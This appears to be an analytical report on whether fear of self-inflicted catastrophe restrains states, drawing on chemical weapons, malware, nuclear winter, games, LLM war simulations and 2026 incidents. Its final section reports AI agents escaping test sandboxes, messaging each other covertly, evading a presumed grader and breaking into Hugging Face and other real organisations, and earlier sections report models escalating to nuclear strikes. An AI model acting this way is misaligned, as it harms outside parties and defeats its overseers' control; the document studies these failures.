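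The choice of victims is consistent with the idea that fear of retaliation limited the use of gas. Japan used gas against China, which had none. Germany murdered millions of people in gas chambers but, as *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) notes, never used gas against a power that could reply in kind. (The report, from the American defence think tank CNAS, is an earlier version of Lamberth and Scharre's article.) Germany also had nerve agents, which the Allies did not. By some accounts, Hitler's chemical advisers wrongly told him that the Allies probably had them too. If so, this mistake helped to preserve restraint.

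Fear of retaliation does not explain every case of restraint. In a chapter of *The Culture of National Security*, the political scientists Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald list wars in which armies did not use gas even though the enemy could not retaliate with it, including the Korean War and the French wars in Indochina and Algeria. The United States also did not use gas against Japan when there was no threat of retaliation and, they argue, gas offered a clear advantage. They credit a norm against using gas. In Price's account, gas was unusual because diplomats had condemned it before anyone had an effective gas weapon, so any use seemed to be a violation.

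*Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* reports a 1944 survey of American soldiers in Hawaii. Up to 91% supported using gas against Japan, but only 24% wanted to use it first, and 67% wanted it only in retaliation. This suggests that most of them accepted the norm against first use, though some may only have wanted to avoid being gassed themselves.

The historian Bret Devereaux argues in a 2020 blog essay, *Collections*, that armies do without gas because it does not work in modern warfare. CNAS partly disagrees, because even the threat of gas makes enemy soldiers wear masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot. But it thinks states still judged that advantage too small to justify the suffering and the likely retaliation. If gas was worth little, its non-use is weak evidence that shared fear restrains states, for the same reason as the American renunciation of germ weapons.

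Legro (1994) gives the most detailed explanation in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, which examines why some accidents led to escalation while others did not. The accidental bombing of London in 1940 ended restraint in the air. Accidents with gas were at least as alarming, but none ended restraint. In 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge used mustard gas and killed several Germans. German commanders assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In 1941 the German command received five reports that Soviet forces had used gas, and twelve German soldiers had mustard wounds, but the army judged the evidence insufficient. When a German shell hit an Allied gas store at Anzio in Italy and the cloud drifted towards the German lines, the Allied commander explained that it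 was an accident and his opponent believed him.

Legro's answer is organisational culture, meaning a service's shared beliefs about how to fight. German doctrine relied on fast encirclement, and gas slowed an advance, clogged supply lines and needed central control. British officers disliked the civilian chemists who came with gas, and the Royal Air Force wanted its bombers to carry explosives and incendiaries. Both armies therefore looked for reasons to ignore incidents. The RAF, however, believed in bombing cities, and Britain treated the raid on London as a reason to do so. Organisational culture fits the outcome in all seven episodes of submarine, air and gas warfare that Legro compares, while the best rival theory fits three. That is impressive, but the episodes come from one war, and Legro judged both the cultures and the outcomes. It is also hard to separate a cultural dislike of gas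 from a sound judgement that it would not help. In a later essay, *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (2000), Legro adds that many of Germany's newest agents were not ready for delivery, raw materials were short, and fear of Allied retaliation influenced the armed forces.

If Legro is right, a false report that the enemy has released an AI system would not necessarily end restraint. An army that distrusted such systems might dismiss the report, while one that had built its plans around them might treat it as permission to use its own. In *Culture and Preferences in the International Cooperation Two-Step*, Legro argues more broadly that the cultures of bureaucracies shape what states want before they start to bargain. If so, shared fear would have to take hold inside the armed services as well as among political leaders to restrain a state.

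### Churchill's request and the German collapse

On 6 July 1944, with flying bombs falling on London, Churchill asked his chiefs of staff for a cold-blooded study of whether using gas would benefit Britain. He said he would not use it unless it was a matter of life or death or would shorten the war by a year, and he dismissed moral objections as a question of fashion. In a memorandum of 27 July, the planners said gas might help break through German lines if the Allied advance in France or Italy stalled. But the chiefs advised against it, partly because Germany could retaliate against British cities. Legro adds that they did not want gas to displace explosives in the bombers. Churchill said he was not convinced, but he accepted their advice.

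He made this request when Britain was winning, and one of his conditions for using gas was that it be a matter of life or death. In 1940, when Britain expected an invasion, it had planned to use gas on its own soil, against ports that the Germans might capture, despite the harm this would do there.

Germany also faced a threat to its survival in 1945 and still did not use gas. The army feared that an accident would give the Allies a pretext to use gas, so it ordered its stocks moved out of the Allies' path and gave them top priority on scarce transport. On 18 April an accident at a depot in central Germany contaminated the surrounding area for twenty kilometres. The army then recommended halting the transfers and telling the Allies where the gas was. Hitler refused, but the Allies did not respond to the accident with gas. This is the best evidence from either world war against the view that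 a losing side will use any weapon it has left.

Hitler himself is much weaker evidence for restraint. On 19 March 1945 he ordered the destruction of every transport, communications, industrial and supply facility in Germany that the enemy could use. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, had argued that the German people would need them to survive. By Speer's account, Hitler replied that if the war was lost the nation was lost too, and that there was no need to preserve even the basis for a primitive existence. The order could not have won the war, so it went beyond gambling for resurrection. A leader who thinks this way gives the future almost no weight, so no catastrophe after defeat would deter him.

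Speer, army officers, factory managers and local officials obstructed much of the order. Speer had good reason to exaggerate his own part, but most of the facilities survived. The officials expected to live in Germany after the war, so its bridges and power stations still mattered to them. Something similar may have happened with gas. Legro cites the historian Frederic Brown's suggestion that Hitler may have ordered gas attacks that his subordinates did not carry out. A desperate leader may therefore still be restrained if he needs the help of people who expect to live on after the war. Blowing up a country's industry takes thousands of people, many of whom live beside the things they are told to destroy, but releasing an AI system might take only a few engineers, who would not see the damage in advance.

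### Malware: the attack on Iraq's banks and NotPetya

Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American officials prepared a cyberattack that would have frozen billions of dollars in Saddam Hussein's bank accounts and crippled his government's finances. John Markoff and Thom Shanker, who revealed the plan in the *New York Times* in 2009, reported that officials were confident it would work. The Bush administration did not approve the attack, because it feared the damage would spread through the Middle East to Europe and perhaps to the United States.

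This is probably the clearest case of fear of blowback restraining a state at war. Iraq could not have answered in kind, so fear of retaliation does not explain the decision, and no treaty covered such attacks. The administration did approve an attack on Iraqi communications that disrupted telephone service in neighbouring countries, because it considered that limited damage acceptable.

The United States gave up little by holding back, however, because it expected to win easily. Suppose it had a 95% chance of victory without the attack and a 97% chance with an attack that stayed under control, but saw a 5% risk that the attack would start a financial crisis. It would have held back if it considered a crisis worse than victory by at least 43% of the gap between victory and defeat. A losing state with the same fear might have decided differently. A crisis would also have hurt the United States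 far more than Iraq, whose economy depended much less on world finance after twelve years of sanctions.

The NotPetya attack of 27 June 2017, by contrast, spread within hours from Ukraine to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The United States and Britain say that Russian military intelligence hackers hid the malware in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. Russia denies responsibility. NotPetya looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but its victims had no working way to recover their data. It moved from machine to machine by itself, partly with a tool that the American National Security Agency had developed and lost to thieves. The White House later estimated the damage at about $10 billion. The malware also hit companies in Russia, including the state-controlled oil company Rosneft.

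Nobody outside Russia knows whether the hackers expected the worm to spread back there. They may have misjudged how far it would spread, or been willing to accept some damage to Russian firms in order to harm Ukraine. The damage in Russia does not seem to have stopped them. In October 2017 another piece of malware, Bad Rabbit, which Britain also attributes to Russian military intelligence, did most of its damage in Russia.

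The wipers that hit Ukraine at the start of the full-scale invasion in 2022 mostly stayed inside the networks they were aimed at. Fear of another NotPetya is one possible reason, though targeted attacks may also have served the invasion better. Stuxnet, an earlier worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, escaped from an Iranian uranium plant and infected about 100,000 computers, but by design it did damage only where it found the particular equipment the plant used. As with gas, states usually responded to blowback by aiming their weapons better.

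An AI cyber agent might be much harder to control. NotPetya could only do what its code specified, and engineers stopped it with software patches and rebuilt the damaged machines from backups, which took Maersk about ten days. Patching known weaknesses would not stop an agent that could find new ones, and containing it would depend on its makers predicting what it would do.

### Nuclear winter

Nuclear winter is the closest comparison for a catastrophe that harms everyone. In 1983 Carl Sagan, Owen Brian Toon and other scientists argued that a nuclear war would change the climate. Soot from burning cities would rise above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. The sun would heat the soot and lift it further, and it would spread around the world and block sunlight for years. In later models by Toon, Alan Robock and their colleagues, a war between the United States and Russia that produced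 150 million tonnes of smoke would cool the world by about 7 or 8 degrees Celsius. Harvests would fail even in countries that had not been bombed.

In their 2012 article "Self-assured destruction", Robock and Toon argue that even a nuclear first strike that prevented any retaliation could destroy the attacker, because smoke from the victim's cities would starve the attacker's own people. Mutual assured destruction, the usual account of nuclear deterrence, holds instead that the attacker will be destroyed because the victim will strike back.

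Other scientists doubt that the effect would be so large. A group at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, calculated in 2018 that a regional war would put much less soot into the upper atmosphere than Robock and Toon's group had estimated. The two groups disagree mainly about how much material in a city would burn and how high the smoke would rise, and no one can test either at full scale.

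The theory reached leaders. In 1985 Ronald Reagan spoke of scientists who believed that nobody could win a nuclear war because it would wreck the earth, and Mikhail Gorbachev later said that the research had been a great stimulus to act. The two governments began to cut their arsenals, but they had many other reasons, including cost and the end of the Cold War. The Pentagon told Congress in 1985 that nuclear winter did not call for a change in American strategy. The political scientist Lynn Eden found that American planners had for decades calculated the damage from blast but not from fire. Smoke from those fires is what would cause a nuclear winter, so the planners' calculations could not account for it.

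Nuclear winter cannot explain why nobody used nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1983, because nobody had described it yet. Since then, its deterrent effect has been hard to separate from that of retaliation, which would kill faster and more surely. The United States and Russia still plan to answer a large attack with a large one. Similarly, in the even war, each side threatens to answer a release with its own, even though that would add to the shared catastrophe. The nuclear threat may be a sensible deterrent, but carrying it out after an attack would make the winter worse for survivors on both sides.

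### Which restraints have held

Weapons that harm their user are a small part of the history of restraint. A table in CNAS's report lists 44 attempts to limit weapons, from ancient bans on poisoned arrows to the treaty on cluster munitions. Only three involved no explicit agreement, and the report counts all three as successes: Germany's withdrawal of its sawback bayonet in the First World War, and American and Soviet restraint over anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs. Three cases are too few to show that tacit restraint works better than treaties, and failed attempts at tacit restraint are harder to notice because they leave no written record.

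Lamberth and Scharre, writing for CNAS, find that a weapon's military value matters most in whether states restrain its use. States have kept nuclear weapons, which are far more terrible than gas, because no other weapon can do what they do. Complete bans have held better than rules about how to use a weapon, since an enemy can easily see whether anyone has used gas but not whether a bombing raid was meant for the docks or the houses beside them. Restraint also lasts longer when few states have to take part. An agreement's legal status makes little difference. By these tests, advanced AI looks difficult to restrain because governments value it highly and nobody could define "no AI" as clearly as "no gas", although only a few states can build the most powerful systems.

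The motives in the table almost never include blowback. The usual ones are to spare soldiers needless suffering, to protect civilians and to avoid an arms race. The closest case is the limit on nuclear tests. These tests sent fallout over the testing states' own people, and the two superpowers signed a treaty limiting them in 1963. Anti-satellite weapons can also harm their user, since the debris can stay in orbit for years and threaten everyone's satellites, but states have tested them anyway. China destroyed one of its own satellites in 2007. Russia did the same in 2021, which forced the crew of the International Space Station, including Russian cosmonauts, to take shelter.

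Germany withdrew its serrated bayonet, without any agreement, after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing prisoners who carried it. This was retaliation, since the harm came from the enemy, but it had the features that would help blowback restrain a weapon's user. The harm came quickly and was likely enough to frighten German soldiers, who had no protection against it and could use a plain bayonet just as well.

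### When blowback restrains

| Case | How soon the harm returns | How sure it is | Protection for the user | Cost of holding back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine from cylinders, 1915 | Minutes | Depends on the wind | Crude masks, later good ones | Seemed high in a deadlock | Armies switched to shells |
| Attack on Iraq's banks, 2003 | Probably days | Uncertain | Little | Low | Called off |
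| NotPetya, 2017 | Hours | Likely for firms linked to Ukraine | Patches and backups | Probably modest | Released |
| Nuclear winter | Weeks, then years | Disputed | None | High for states that rely on nuclear threats | No known change in war plans |

Rapid harm to the user was not enough by itself to produce restraint. The chlorine at Loos blew back faster than any other weapon here, and the British went on using gas. A total lack of protection was not enough either. Nobody could shelter a country from a nuclear winter, yet war plans stayed much the same. The effect of certainty is harder to judge. The Americans held back in 2003 even though the harm was only possible, but the possible harm was great and the gain small.

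How much a state stood to lose by holding back best distinguishes the cases, though NotPetya is an exception, and four cases are too few to show how much each feature matters. Armies accepted blowback when they thought a weapon might win the war, and they found technical ways to prevent it where they could. Fast, certain harm to the user, with no protection against it, should matter most when the gain is large enough to tempt a government but not large enough to make it accept any risk.

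AI would probably resemble nuclear winter in that its user would be unprotected and a state would give up a lot by holding back. Nobody knows whether the harm from AI would be fast or certain. The precedent that best supports the idea that shared fear restrains states is the American decision not to use such a weapon in 2003, but the United States was about to win without it.

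## Experiments: how people and AI models act when a shared disaster looms

In the historical cases, fear of blowback is hard to separate from fear of retaliation, moral norms and doubts about whether the weapon worked. An experimenter can change one of these and keep the others fixed. But nobody's country is at stake in an experiment, so the results are better evidence of what makes restraint more or less likely than of how often real leaders would hold back.

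### Games in which a group can lose everything

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, an average of €20 per student, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing it, depending on the group.

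At a 90% risk of disaster, students would keep an average of €4 each if their group paid nothing, and €20 each if everyone paid a fair share. At a 10% risk, paying nothing would leave them with €36 on average. Five of the ten groups reached the target at a 90% risk, one of ten at 50%, and none of ten at 10%. Groups showed more restraint when disaster was more likely, as in the even war. But half the groups facing a 90% risk failed, though they could easily afford to prevent the disaster. The groups that failed came close to the target on average, which suggests that the students understood the danger and hoped somebody else would pay the last few euros.

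Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, varied what players knew about the danger. They put 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for a common pool. The first ten cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each, and every chip in the pool paid 5 cents to each of the ten players. If the pool was too small, every player lost about €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged contributions, but neither was binding.

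Some groups knew that the pool needed exactly 150 chips and that failure would cost €15. Others knew the pool needed 150 chips but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. For the remaining groups, the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200, and a spinning wheel set the number only after everyone had paid.

| What the players did not know | Groups that escaped disaster | Average number of chips in the pool | Players who gave less than they had pledged |
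|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 151 | 2% |
| The size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 156 | 2% |
| The danger point | 0 of 10 | 77 | 82% |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 80 | 75% |

Players did well when they didn't know how bad the disaster would be, but badly when they didn't know the danger point. In 16 of the 20 groups that didn't know the danger point, players bought so few chips that disaster was certain. In the other four, disaster was at least 80% likely, and it happened in all four. On average, these players had pledged slightly more than those who knew the danger point, but then gave about half as much.

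The incentives explain most of this. Suppose the danger point is 150 and the other nine players give 15 chips each. A player who gives nothing saves €6 but loses €15 in the disaster and another 75 cents in chip payments, so everyone has good reason to contribute. If the danger point could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip above 100 lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the player who buys the chip, plus the 5-cent payment, but a chip from the expensive batch costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group. Everyone would be better off if all the players bought every chip, but no individual gains by buying the expensive ones, so uncertainty about the danger point turns a game of trust into a prisoner's dilemma.

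### Nobody knows the danger point for AI

In the even war, release is a single act with a known 10% risk. Real armies could give a system slightly more computing power, network access or freedom to act each month. At some step its operators would lose the ability to take it back, but nobody knows which. If both sides knew that a system would escape as soon as it could copy itself, each would have an obvious place to stop and would know that the other had the same reason to stop there. Without such a point, each extension gives one side a military gain while adding a small risk for both. Two governments could therefore agree that losing control would be terrible and still lose it gradually.

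The game also shows how precisely players would have to know the danger point. If it lies within a range of R chips, each extra chip is worth 15/R euros plus 5 cents to its buyer. That covers the €1 price only if R is below about 16, so the players would have to know that the danger point was between roughly 142 and 158. In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range and found such a dividing line, with groups often avoiding disaster when the range was narrow and almost never when it was wide. Estimates of when an AI system becomes uncontrollable are far less precise than that.

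Even an uncertain danger point makes groups cooperate a little more. A review of this research in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups facing no threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg's theory predicted that players who did not know the danger point would contribute nothing, but they contributed roughly 80 chips per group. These players knew the odds, whereas governments do not know the odds for AI. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, some experiments find that groups do worse when they don't know the odds, and others find no significant difference.

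Two countries equally exposed to a disaster would each get half the benefit of preventing it, a larger share than the tenth each student got from a chip. In other ways, the games make restraint look easier than it would be in war. The players were not enemies, so nobody gained when another player lost. They could also talk, and later experiments of this type found that communication helped, especially when some players started out richer than others. A country at war that slowed its AI programme would also give its enemy an advantage, whereas students who bought chips only made themselves poorer.

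### Surveys on the use of forbidden weapons

In survey experiments, researchers give people slightly different stories about a war and compare their answers. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in Syria, and that the president could attack the site with either conventional or nuclear weapons. The civilian death toll was the same either way. When both options had a 90% chance of success, about one in five people preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike had only a 45% chance, about half did.

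Sagan and Valentino (2017) described a hypothetical war with Iran to survey respondents. Invading the country would kill 20,000 American soldiers, while a nuclear strike on an Iranian city would kill 100,000 civilians and shock the government into surrender. About 56% of respondents preferred the nuclear strike, and nearly half still preferred it when it would kill two million.

These results suggest that a norm against a weapon does little to prevent its use once the weapon promises a real military gain, which agrees with CNAS's finding that military value matters most. Neither story had the bomb harming Americans, so the results don't show how people respond to the risk of blowback. A closer test would tell some respondents that the weapon had a 10% chance of devastating their own country, and vary that chance and the prospect of defeat.

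Experiments on autonomous weapons bear more directly on the question. Horowitz (2016) found that Americans became more willing to develop such weapons when they heard that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. Support for restraint therefore depended partly on what the enemy was doing, as in a trust game. The American soldiers surveyed in Hawaii in 1944 felt much the same way about gas. But Horowitz's respondents were judging weapons like drones, whose failures stay local.

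In experiments with British members of parliament and the British public, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) varied how much control people kept over a weapon, and found that a nuclear threat could be more credible if an automated system would carry it out. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) attributes this advantage precisely to the reduction in human control. A government could use the same effect by placing an uncontrollable AI where it would escape if the enemy advanced, then announcing that officials could no longer intervene. Fear of losing control would still influence both sides, but one side would use it to make the other give way. If both tried this, neither could easily back down.

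Most survey respondents will never make such a decision, and they spend a minute or two on questions that a cabinet would debate for days. They also accept the probabilities they are given, whereas leaders would suspect their own intelligence services of getting them wrong. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied American war games from 1958 to 1972, in which officials and military officers played the country's leaders. He found the players much more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than these surveys would suggest.

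### War games with human players

War games let people argue, bluff and respond to each other, but very few test whether fear of losing control leads anyone to hold back. The RAND exercise in which participants faced a cyberattack by rogue AI agents began after the loss of control, so it could show how officials would respond to an escaped system, but not whether fear would have stopped them from releasing it.

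In an earlier RAND war game, described by Wong and colleagues in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), players commanded forces with many autonomous weapons during a crisis in East Asia. They changed how much freedom their machines had in order to signal resolve, rather than treating autonomy mainly as a danger to themselves. Schwartz and Horowitz's survey included the same bargaining tactic, but here the players came up with it themselves. The machines' speed also led to unintended escalation. This was only one game, and its machines could misfire but not spread.

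Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise created by researchers in Britain, comes closest to the race for superintelligence. Teams play governments and AI companies over an imagined decade or more, and decide how much to spend on AI capability and how much on safety. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, summarises what facilitators observed in 43 games over four years. Races between the teams were destabilising, and rivals often made international agreements but struggled to keep them. Good outcomes usually depended on cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete.

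This gives modest support to the idea that people who see the danger look for a way out. But the players did so by negotiating, and the claim is about restraint without an agreement. The evidence also consists of impressions from the facilitators, who wrote the rules that determined how dangerous the AI systems were. Nobody ran the same game with and without the risk of losing control, a comparison that would show what fear contributes.

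Human games have a further weakness that bears on the discounting objection. If a player wins in the last round with a system that would have escaped five years later, the rules may record the escape, but the player does not have to live through it. Players also do not face prison if they lose, as a leader might expect to after a defeat. They may take risks out of curiosity, or hold back because they want colleagues to think them responsible.

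### Language models in charge of states

Researchers can run many more games if language models play the states. In the best-known early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models run eight invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old, so their escalation rates are weak evidence about current systems. Later researchers kept the study's basic method of giving a model a country and a list of actions.

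Payne, of King's College London, put three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in charge of two rival nuclear powers. In each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. Neither side chose any of the eight options that involved a concession in any game. Full nuclear war happened three times, but only Google's Gemini 3 Flash deliberately chose it.

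The other two full nuclear wars came from a rule that resembles loss of control. Any nuclear move, even a threat, had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming a move up to three steps higher on the list. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and limited strikes in the other, and accidents turned both into attacks on cities. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games, but accidents did not put the models off nuclear moves. In several games, the models described an accident as useful because the enemy might now think them reckless.

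That result is discouraging for the claim, but Payne's scoring explains much of it. Territory went to whichever side had made the more extreme move, so an accident tended to help the side that suffered it. Heavy fighting wore down both armies, but the game had no equivalent of C, the harm from a catastrophe worse than losing the war. Some instructions also pushed the models towards attack. One scenario stated that the side that struck first would probably survive and dominate, and another described the execution or imprisonment of a defeated government's leaders. The game cannot show whether fear of a shared disaster would restrain anyone, because it barely included one.

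The study does offer some evidence on desperation. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 typically escalated no further than deploying tactical nuclear weapons forward without firing them, and it lost all four games it played against other models. When the game ended on a fixed turn and the side with less territory lost, it typically escalated to just short of full nuclear war, and it won six of eight. The games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not be the only cause. Still, the pattern resembles gambling for resurrection, in which leaders facing defeat take large risks to save their careers or lives. The model had no career or life to lose, but it was continuing a story in which defeat was final.

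In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 76 short scenarios of nuclear crises, with different real countries in the deciding role, and asked each model to recommend one of five responses. Depending on the model, between 8% and 23% of the answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons, and nearly all of these recommended threats rather than use. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 1.9% of its answers.

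This rate is far below Payne's 95%, partly because it counts individual choices while Payne's figure counts whole games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 1.9% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 45% of games would include at least one. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the scoring, the stories and the escalation that builds up when two models respond to each other.

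Jensen and colleagues also tried sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and mentioning a nuclear strike as an option. This raised the rate of nuclear recommendations in only three of the eight models. The answers were also unstable. When the researchers asked the same model the same question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions. A single simulated crisis is therefore weak evidence of what the same model would do next time.

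*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the formal models. It contains 1,535 stories about dangerous situations, each built around a standard two-player game, and measures how often 15 models choose what is best for both players together. The models did so in 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas and 57% of the trust games. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, and fears both falling behind and releasing technology that nobody can control. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast recommended speeding up, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 recommended a limit. Across all the prisoner's dilemmas, Grok chose the cooperative option 2% of the time and Claude 98%, so a government's choice of model could matter more than the structure of the situation.

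The models did better at Chicken, choosing what was best for both in 77% of cases. In this game each side does best by pressing on while the other yields, but if both press on, both get their worst result. The even war becomes Chicken if a second release more than doubles the danger, as it might if two escaped systems made each other harder to contain. If the second release added 15 percentage points of risk, then for any C between 1.3 and 2.2, each side would want to release alone but would hold back if the enemy had already released. Several models that rarely cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma cooperated in most games of Chicken, with DeepSeek V3.2 going from 8% to 87%. This is the best evidence from the simulations that a shared disaster can restrain an otherwise selfish player.

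The restraint was fragile, though. When the researchers added numerical gains and losses to the stories, the models' choices became more selfish in the prisoner's dilemmas and Chicken. An army that gave a model its estimates of advantage and risk might therefore get more aggressive advice than one that described the same situation in words. In Chicken, the share of games in which both sides pressed on also rose from 6% to 26% when the players could exchange messages, and to 38% when they had contracts, because models that expected the other side to yield often pressed on. A belligerent that announced its fear of its AI system might encourage its enemy to release one. A trusted mediator who privately advised both sides improved results most across all the games, but two states at war are unlikely to have one.

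These stories are artificial too, since another language model wrote them. In the main results, each model played against itself, which makes coordination easier than it would be between different models. Scores fell by about six points on average when different models were paired.

The AI Frontiers guest commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) objects to the whole approach, arguing that no president or party chairman would hand a nuclear decision to a machine or follow its advice against their own judgement. This argument is persuasive for nuclear launches but less reassuring for a cyber agent or an automated research programme, where the AI system is itself the weapon and may make many small decisions that no leader sees.

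Models are also poor stand-ins for leaders. In a war game about a crisis between the United States and China, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that language models responded more aggressively than national security experts. Payne suggests that this sort of difference may arise because models lack fear, which helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. If that is right, these simulations leave out the emotion that the claim relies on, and their results are better evidence of the advice a frightened leader might receive than of what that leader would do.

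## Deployed AI systems: how well developers judge what they can control

The players in those experiments knew the odds of disaster because the researchers told them. A general would have to rely on engineers to judge the risk, and in the evenly matched war, underestimating it can be enough to end restraint. AI companies had to make a smaller version of this judgement in 2026, when they tested powerful agents inside computer systems they believed they had sealed off. Two of the leading companies were wrong, even though they had time and faced no enemy.

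### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, without the safeguards used in OpenAI's public products, so that the tests would show the models' full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand. The agents found previously unknown flaws in a service that supplied them with software, and used it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other companies.

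The agents were looking for a way to pass the test, and nobody had told them to attack a real company. Many of them had tasks that may have had no solution. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the attack for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many believed that an automated grader would check how they had found their answers, and went to great lengths to get round this check, which OpenAI had never built. An engineer trying to predict their behaviour would have had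 to guess both their abilities and this false belief.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact their report, and relied on often unreliable AI agents to read most of the records. They did not examine how OpenAI had responded to earlier warnings. The account of that response comes from OpenAI, though much of it is unflattering enough to be credible.

The first signs came two months before the attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to the cyber tests and the agents' improvised message board, according to OpenAI's technical report. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity knocked out the software service. OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of the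 service. It shut them out and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day agents were on the internet again.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until 20 July, nine days after the break-in began and about eight weeks after its staff had first seen an agent on the internet.

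Trusting the sandbox was an understandable mistake, because nobody knew about the flaws. The decision of 27 June is a bigger problem for the claim that shared fear would restrain armies, because the responders underrated evidence they already had. The leaders who handled the outage in July did not understand what the message board meant, although colleagues had seen it in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act as well as a failure to notice. An army could easily have the same problem, and its generals' fear would then depend on which warnings reached them.

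This was a small-scale loss of control. OpenAI lost control of a set of tests but could still switch its models off, and Chin and colleagues point out that losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it higher up. Even so, switching the models off took longer than it should have, although staff were searching their own company's computers with no enemy interfering. By 23 July they had reported shutting down everything that used the family of models mainly responsible, but on 29 July they found and shut down another version.

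### Anthropic's unsealed tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations in six of the 141,006 runs in which they could have reached the internet. The earliest case dated from April, about three months before the search. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed anything.

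Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and had believed this itself, but a misunderstanding with the outside company that provided the test environment had left the connection open. Because the models had no barrier to break, these cases are weaker evidence than the Hugging Face attack of what AI systems can escape from. They are better evidence of how easily a developer can be wrong about something as basic as whether a machine is online.

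The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a real company's systems in all four of its runs and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be a real attack if it were on the real internet, but concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. It published malicious software that ran on 15 real machines. The newest model, an internal research version, stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic saw some grounds for optimism in this, but warned that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

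At first Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure to give the models the right aims. Over the next six weeks it came to see them as more serious. In August it found a fourth case while collecting material for METR. SecurityWeek reports that in that case an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's system in January, and that Anthropic's first search had missed a batch of records. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million records and found no further cases. In its September assessment, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

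Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 had internet access by design and took unauthorised actions there, so a faulty connection cannot explain every such case.

### How often developers misjudge their control

The earlier example of two armies assumed that each had a 30% chance of seriously underestimating its risk, which gave a 51% chance that at least one would. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. These 2026 incidents don't give a better estimate than the assumed 30%, because nobody has counted how often developers judged their control correctly.

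A list of known failures is weak evidence of how common failure is, but Anthropic's case is still informative because the company had not detected any problem of its own when it began to search, and it found the first signs the same day. That would have been unlikely if serious misjudgements were rare. However, Anthropic is only one company, and it runs a great many tests.

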